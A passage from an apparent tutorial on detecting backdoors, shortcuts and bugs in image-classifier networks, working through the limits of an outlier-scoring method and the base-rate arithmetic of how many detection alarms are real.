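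Suppose 5 of the 100 pictures in a class lie 10 units away from the rest along one direction, and the ordinary variance is 1 in every direction. The five pictures raise the variance along that direction by 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75, to 5.75, so v points towards them. They also move the average by 0.5, so they each score 9.5² ≈ 90, compared with 0.5² = 0.25 for a typical picture. If some harmless difference between the pictures has a variance of 9 along another direction, v points in that direction instead and the method misses the five.

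Anders and colleagues found shortcuts harder to detect than backdoors. A picture with a backdoor usually comes from another class, so it differs from its neighbours, whereas a picture with a shortcut still has the normal features of its own class. The mirroring bug would be harder still to detect, because it affects half of the pictures. The average would then lie midway between two equal groups. If the groups were 10 units apart, typical pictures in both would score 5² = 25, so there would be no outliers even though v pointed from one group to the other. Plotting the activations along v would show two separate clusters, so the distribution is worth checking as well as the scores.

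### How many alarms are real

If workarounds are rare, most of the alarms from even a fairly accurate test can be false. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of networks contain a workaround, and that a test detects 80% of these but also flags 10% of sound networks. Out of 1,000 networks, the test would flag 40 of the 50 with a workaround and 95 of the 950 without one. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, would be correct.

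Changing one of these rates at a time shows which matters most:

| Change | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| The test detects every workaround | 34% |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 1% | 81% |
| 30% of the networks have a workaround | 77% |

Reducing the test's false alarms helps a great deal, while making it more sensitive hardly helps, which is a reason to work on controls before trying a more powerful probe. The last row shows that it helps to start from a specific suspicion. If a programmer tests only networks that score worse than expected or whose code has just changed, a larger share of them is likely to have something wrong.

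Searching widely, by contrast, makes false alarms more likely. Someone who doesn't know what to look for might probe for 20 variables, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the probes' errors are independent, about 88% of sound networks (1 − 0.9²⁰) will trigger at least one false alarm.

A second test can help separate the real alarms from the false ones. If it has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, it will flag 32 of the 40 networks with workarounds and about 10 of the 95 sound ones, so 77% of the networks flagged by both tests will have workarounds. But two tests that use the same activations are unlikely to err independently, since an unusually disorderly network may trigger both. Matched retraining is a better second test because its mistakes come mainly from chance differences between training runs. It takes too much compute to use on all 1,000 networks,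 but only the 135 flagged by the first test need it.
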